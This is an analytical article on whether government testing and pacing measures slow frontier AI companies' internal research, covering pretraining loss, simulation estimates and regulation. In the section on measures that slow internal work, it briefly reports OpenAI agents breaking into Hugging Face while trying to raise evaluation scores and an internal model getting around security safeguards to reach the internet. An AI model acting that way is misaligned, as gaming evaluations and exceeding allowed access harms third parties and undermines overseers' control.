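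### OpenAI: a sudden improvement in pretraining

OpenAI's data cover only pretraining. Pachocki published the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen.

METR's analysts fitted two straight lines to the points. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

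Improvement sped up in February, three months before CAISI's new agreements, and stayed fast through the summer's government reviews. Testing a finished model can affect this measure only by taking people or chips away from pretraining the next one. If that happened at OpenAI, the effect was too small to show in a line fitted to a handful of models, which would also miss a pause of a few weeks.

A more mundane explanation for the break comes from another LessWrong user, gw (2026), who writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. gw adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called "Spud", from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up through ordinary human research and unused computing power. That seems plausible, and it would make the recent rate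 a poor guide to the next few years. It would not change the conclusion about testing, because OpenAI caught up during the same months.

The measure has critics. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI's models have also split text into units differently over the years, which can distort comparisons.

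Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Capability indexes don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss data. METR's tentative explanation, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

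### Google DeepMind: no significant change

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress when it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

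Of the three companies, Google is the most useful for judging the effect of government tests, because it was new to CAISI's testing in May 2026. A steady index before and after that date could mean that the tests had little effect on internal work, or that they cancelled out a small gain from AI assistance.

The company's account has shifted since then. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that self-improvement had also contributed to a faster launch schedule. The October and November accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since AI can be a large part of a research effort whose total speed hasn't changed. But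 the October figures deserve more weight for the period they cover, because they come from a formal safety report, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking to a journalist.

### How a public delay could reach the research labs

Releasing a model late may affect a company's income, its knowledge of how people use the model, its staff and its training schedule. The evidence on each of these effects is thin, and companies don't publish the numbers needed to measure them.

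A short delay probably reduces revenue only modestly, because customers keep paying for the older model. If a hypothetical company earns $1 billion a month and a new model would add 10%, a 30-day delay costs it $100 million. A large company can cover that from its reserves or from investors without cancelling any research, while a small one might have to cut back. The loss grows if customers move to a rival and stay there.

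Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no amounts. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged competitive disadvantages from slowing down. Neither statement shows that a late release led to less research.

A company also learns from its users, who find failures that its tests missed and show which tasks people want done. OpenAI wanted its limited preview of GPT-5.6 partly for this reason. Internal use can provide some of the same information, since employees run the model for long hours on difficult work and the company can read the logs. It provides less information about uses that are rare among employees, such as medical questions. So a delay may slow product improvements more than it slows research on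 coding and AI development, where employees are heavy users.

Testing takes compute, but perhaps not much by the standards of a frontier company. The 700,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI spent on automated attacks against GPT-5.6 would take a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 GPUs seven hours. Engineers' time is harder to replace, but METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic required only about 15 staff interviews, plus whatever time employees spent preparing data. Keeping technical experts in Washington for the few weeks that CAISI needed them was probably a heavier burden on OpenAI. Anthropic moved a much larger group, more than 100 people, to safeguards and related work, but it chose to do so without any outside tester demanding it.

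The little evidence there is suggests that a late launch does not delay the start of the next model, which is when it would matter most. gw infers from public information that five to six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2, and cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. If both guesses are right, OpenAI began the later run one to three months after Spud, between about April and June 2026. Outsiders were testing GPT-5.5 and then GPT-5.6 in those months, so OpenAI does not seem to have waited for clear results before continuing pretraining.

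Delay could also speed up internal work, because companies use the same kinds of chips to answer customers' questions and to run experiments. Suppose a company has set aside 20% of its chips for a launch and already uses 50% for research. If the launch slips by a month and the company can switch the launch chips to research, researchers have 40% more compute for that month. The real gain would usually be smaller, because serving the old model to customers still occupies chips, and software set up to serve customers may not suit a large training run.

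METR's finding on compute is only indirectly relevant here, but if faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, a month of extra chips might not add much. However, researchers with sole access to a strong model can give it far more computing power than customers could afford. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that companies can use roughly 10,000 times as much as outsiders. An unreleased model can therefore be more productive inside the company than it would be outside.

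Even the direction of the net effect is uncertain. Each effect looks small for a delay of 30 days or less at one of the large companies. The effects of a six-month delay could be larger, because by then the company would have lost customers whose revenue it needed for its next data centre.

### Measures that do slow internal work

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers build AI above a given capability level. Holding back a public release does not do this if the company has already built the model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps aimed at their own work.

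OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Lotz reports a second interruption in September, when OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, as OpenAI's agents tried to raise their scores, but OpenAI paused training because of the breach, not to give testers more time.

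By the start of September Anthropic had announced temporary changes to the pace of its own work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Later that month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

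His November essay gave more specific measures, including a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining the next model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), this delay covers pretraining and not all of Anthropic's research and development. Another measure was closer to a required test. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei says the company "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited its use while testing continued. In this case testing did hold up the company's own staff, because Anthropic chose to test before full internal use. Amodei called such delays costly. Johnson gives no dates, so the length of this one is unknown.

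The third measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Staff can presumably use the model for other work in that time, including safety research. The wait is aimed at the feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one. The date of a public launch barely affects that loop.

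### Why six weeks might become two or three days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The estimate comes from a simulation of AI research. In broad outline, as the group described it when it released the AI Futures Model in December 2025, the simulation works like this:

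1. It multiplies the compute available for training by the efficiency of the company's algorithms. The result, "effective compute", stands for how capable the newest model is.
2. More capable models take over more of the coding in AI research and, later, more of the judgement about which experiments to run.
3. The simulation combines this AI labour with human researchers and with the compute available for experiments, which gives the total research effort.
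4. Research effort makes the algorithms more efficient, though each further gain is harder to find than the last.
5. Better algorithms raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The forecasters can run this many times with different assumptions, with and without a given policy, and compare when AI reaches some milestone.

In a simulation of this kind, delaying one training run interrupts very little of the research loop. Researchers still have their chips, experiments and existing models. They keep finding better algorithms during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use discoveries that would have come too late for a November run. The company does lose six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would make research 6% faster than the old one does, going without it for 42 days sets research back by about 2.4 days. The 6% is invented, but the example shows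 how a six-week delay can shrink to the size of Lifland's estimate.

The 14-day wait delays research more, even though it is shorter, because it applies to each new frontier model and affects how the company uses that model in research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new model makes research 50% faster than the one before. Two weeks without the new model then sets research back nearly five days, and after three models the company is two weeks behind. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid automation would delay AI that can fully automate AI research at the level of the best humans by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

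Amodei has proposed a much longer legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. The estimate generously assumes a start in January 2027 and a wait for every incremental improvement, which would be hard to enforce on a company that constantly updates its internal models.

| Measure | What it holds up | What can continue | Median delay in Lifland's estimates |
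|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days of US government access | Release to trusted partners, and so to the public | All internal work | Not estimated |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | One pretraining run | Experiments, later stages of training, use of existing models | 2–3 days |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Other uses of that model; research with older ones | About 2 weeks, then 4 weeks |
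| Amodei's proposed 60–90-day wait | The same, for all frontier companies | The same | About 2 months, then 3.5–5 months |

In the last two rows, the first figure is for fully automating AI research and the second is for automating nearly all white-collar work.

Lifland and colleagues themselves think the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. It also describes a company that delays a training run "while not stopping R&D". Anthropic was moving technical staff into safeguards and security at the same time, and losing people slows capabilities research. A fair estimate of the effect of everything Anthropic announced in November would therefore be higher than one of the pretraining delay alone.

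Pretraining may also matter more than it used to. Mowshowitz reads the loss data as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. The large gains of 2026, however, came with better pretraining. If a new pretrained model now brings a big jump in research ability, being without it for six weeks delays research more. In the example above, the delay would be almost ten days if the model sped up research by 30% instead of 6%.

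Other objections imply a shorter delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the delay could be close to zero. Companies can also shift their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. They could also use the time to find better training methods, as the simulation assumes.

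Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the American companies are so close together and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay can erase a good part of one company's lead while hardly changing when a dangerous capability first appears, because a competitor may develop it sooner.

The biggest problem with such a simulation is that nobody can check it against history, because no company has yet automated its own research. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. The comparison seems fairly robust: a rule that keeps a strong model out of capabilities research slows that research more than a rule that postpones one training run,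 and a rule that only postpones the public launch probably slows it least.

### Do any rules require tests before internal use?

In late 2026, no general rule requires a government or outside evaluator to test a frontier model before the company's staff use it. The June executive order counts its 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. China's filing rules exempt models that companies don't offer to the public.

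California's SB 53 comes closer to covering internal use. It defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so employees can start using a model before the company publishes the report required by deployment. But a large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the company must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The company can use the model every day while meeting these requirements.

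European law is less clear. The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a model used purely for internal processes does not count as placed on the market if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether using a model to build the next commercial model is "essential" in this sense, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out both sides. The Code of Practice also calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at points they choose. A company could choose internal deployment as one of those points, but the Code does not require a delay there.

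*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* also points out that rules for checking a model at one moment suit public launches better than internal systems, which change continuously. If a law required a test before internal use, regulators would have to decide when a checkpoint becomes a new model. A company may save many checkpoints in one training run, and testing each for a month would nearly halt development.

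For now, internal gates such as OpenAI's blocking alignment tests depend on the companies, which also judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders may disagree much later. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nearly four months earlier, had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date.

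Amodei wants the law to go further and require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects disputed judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

Suppose a law required a 30-day test before staff could use each new frontier model in research, and the company could not start the test until training ended. The company would lose a month of the model's help each time, much as it would under a 30-day waiting period, and the loss would grow as AI took over more of the research. If the law required the test only before public release, staff could use the model as soon as training ended.
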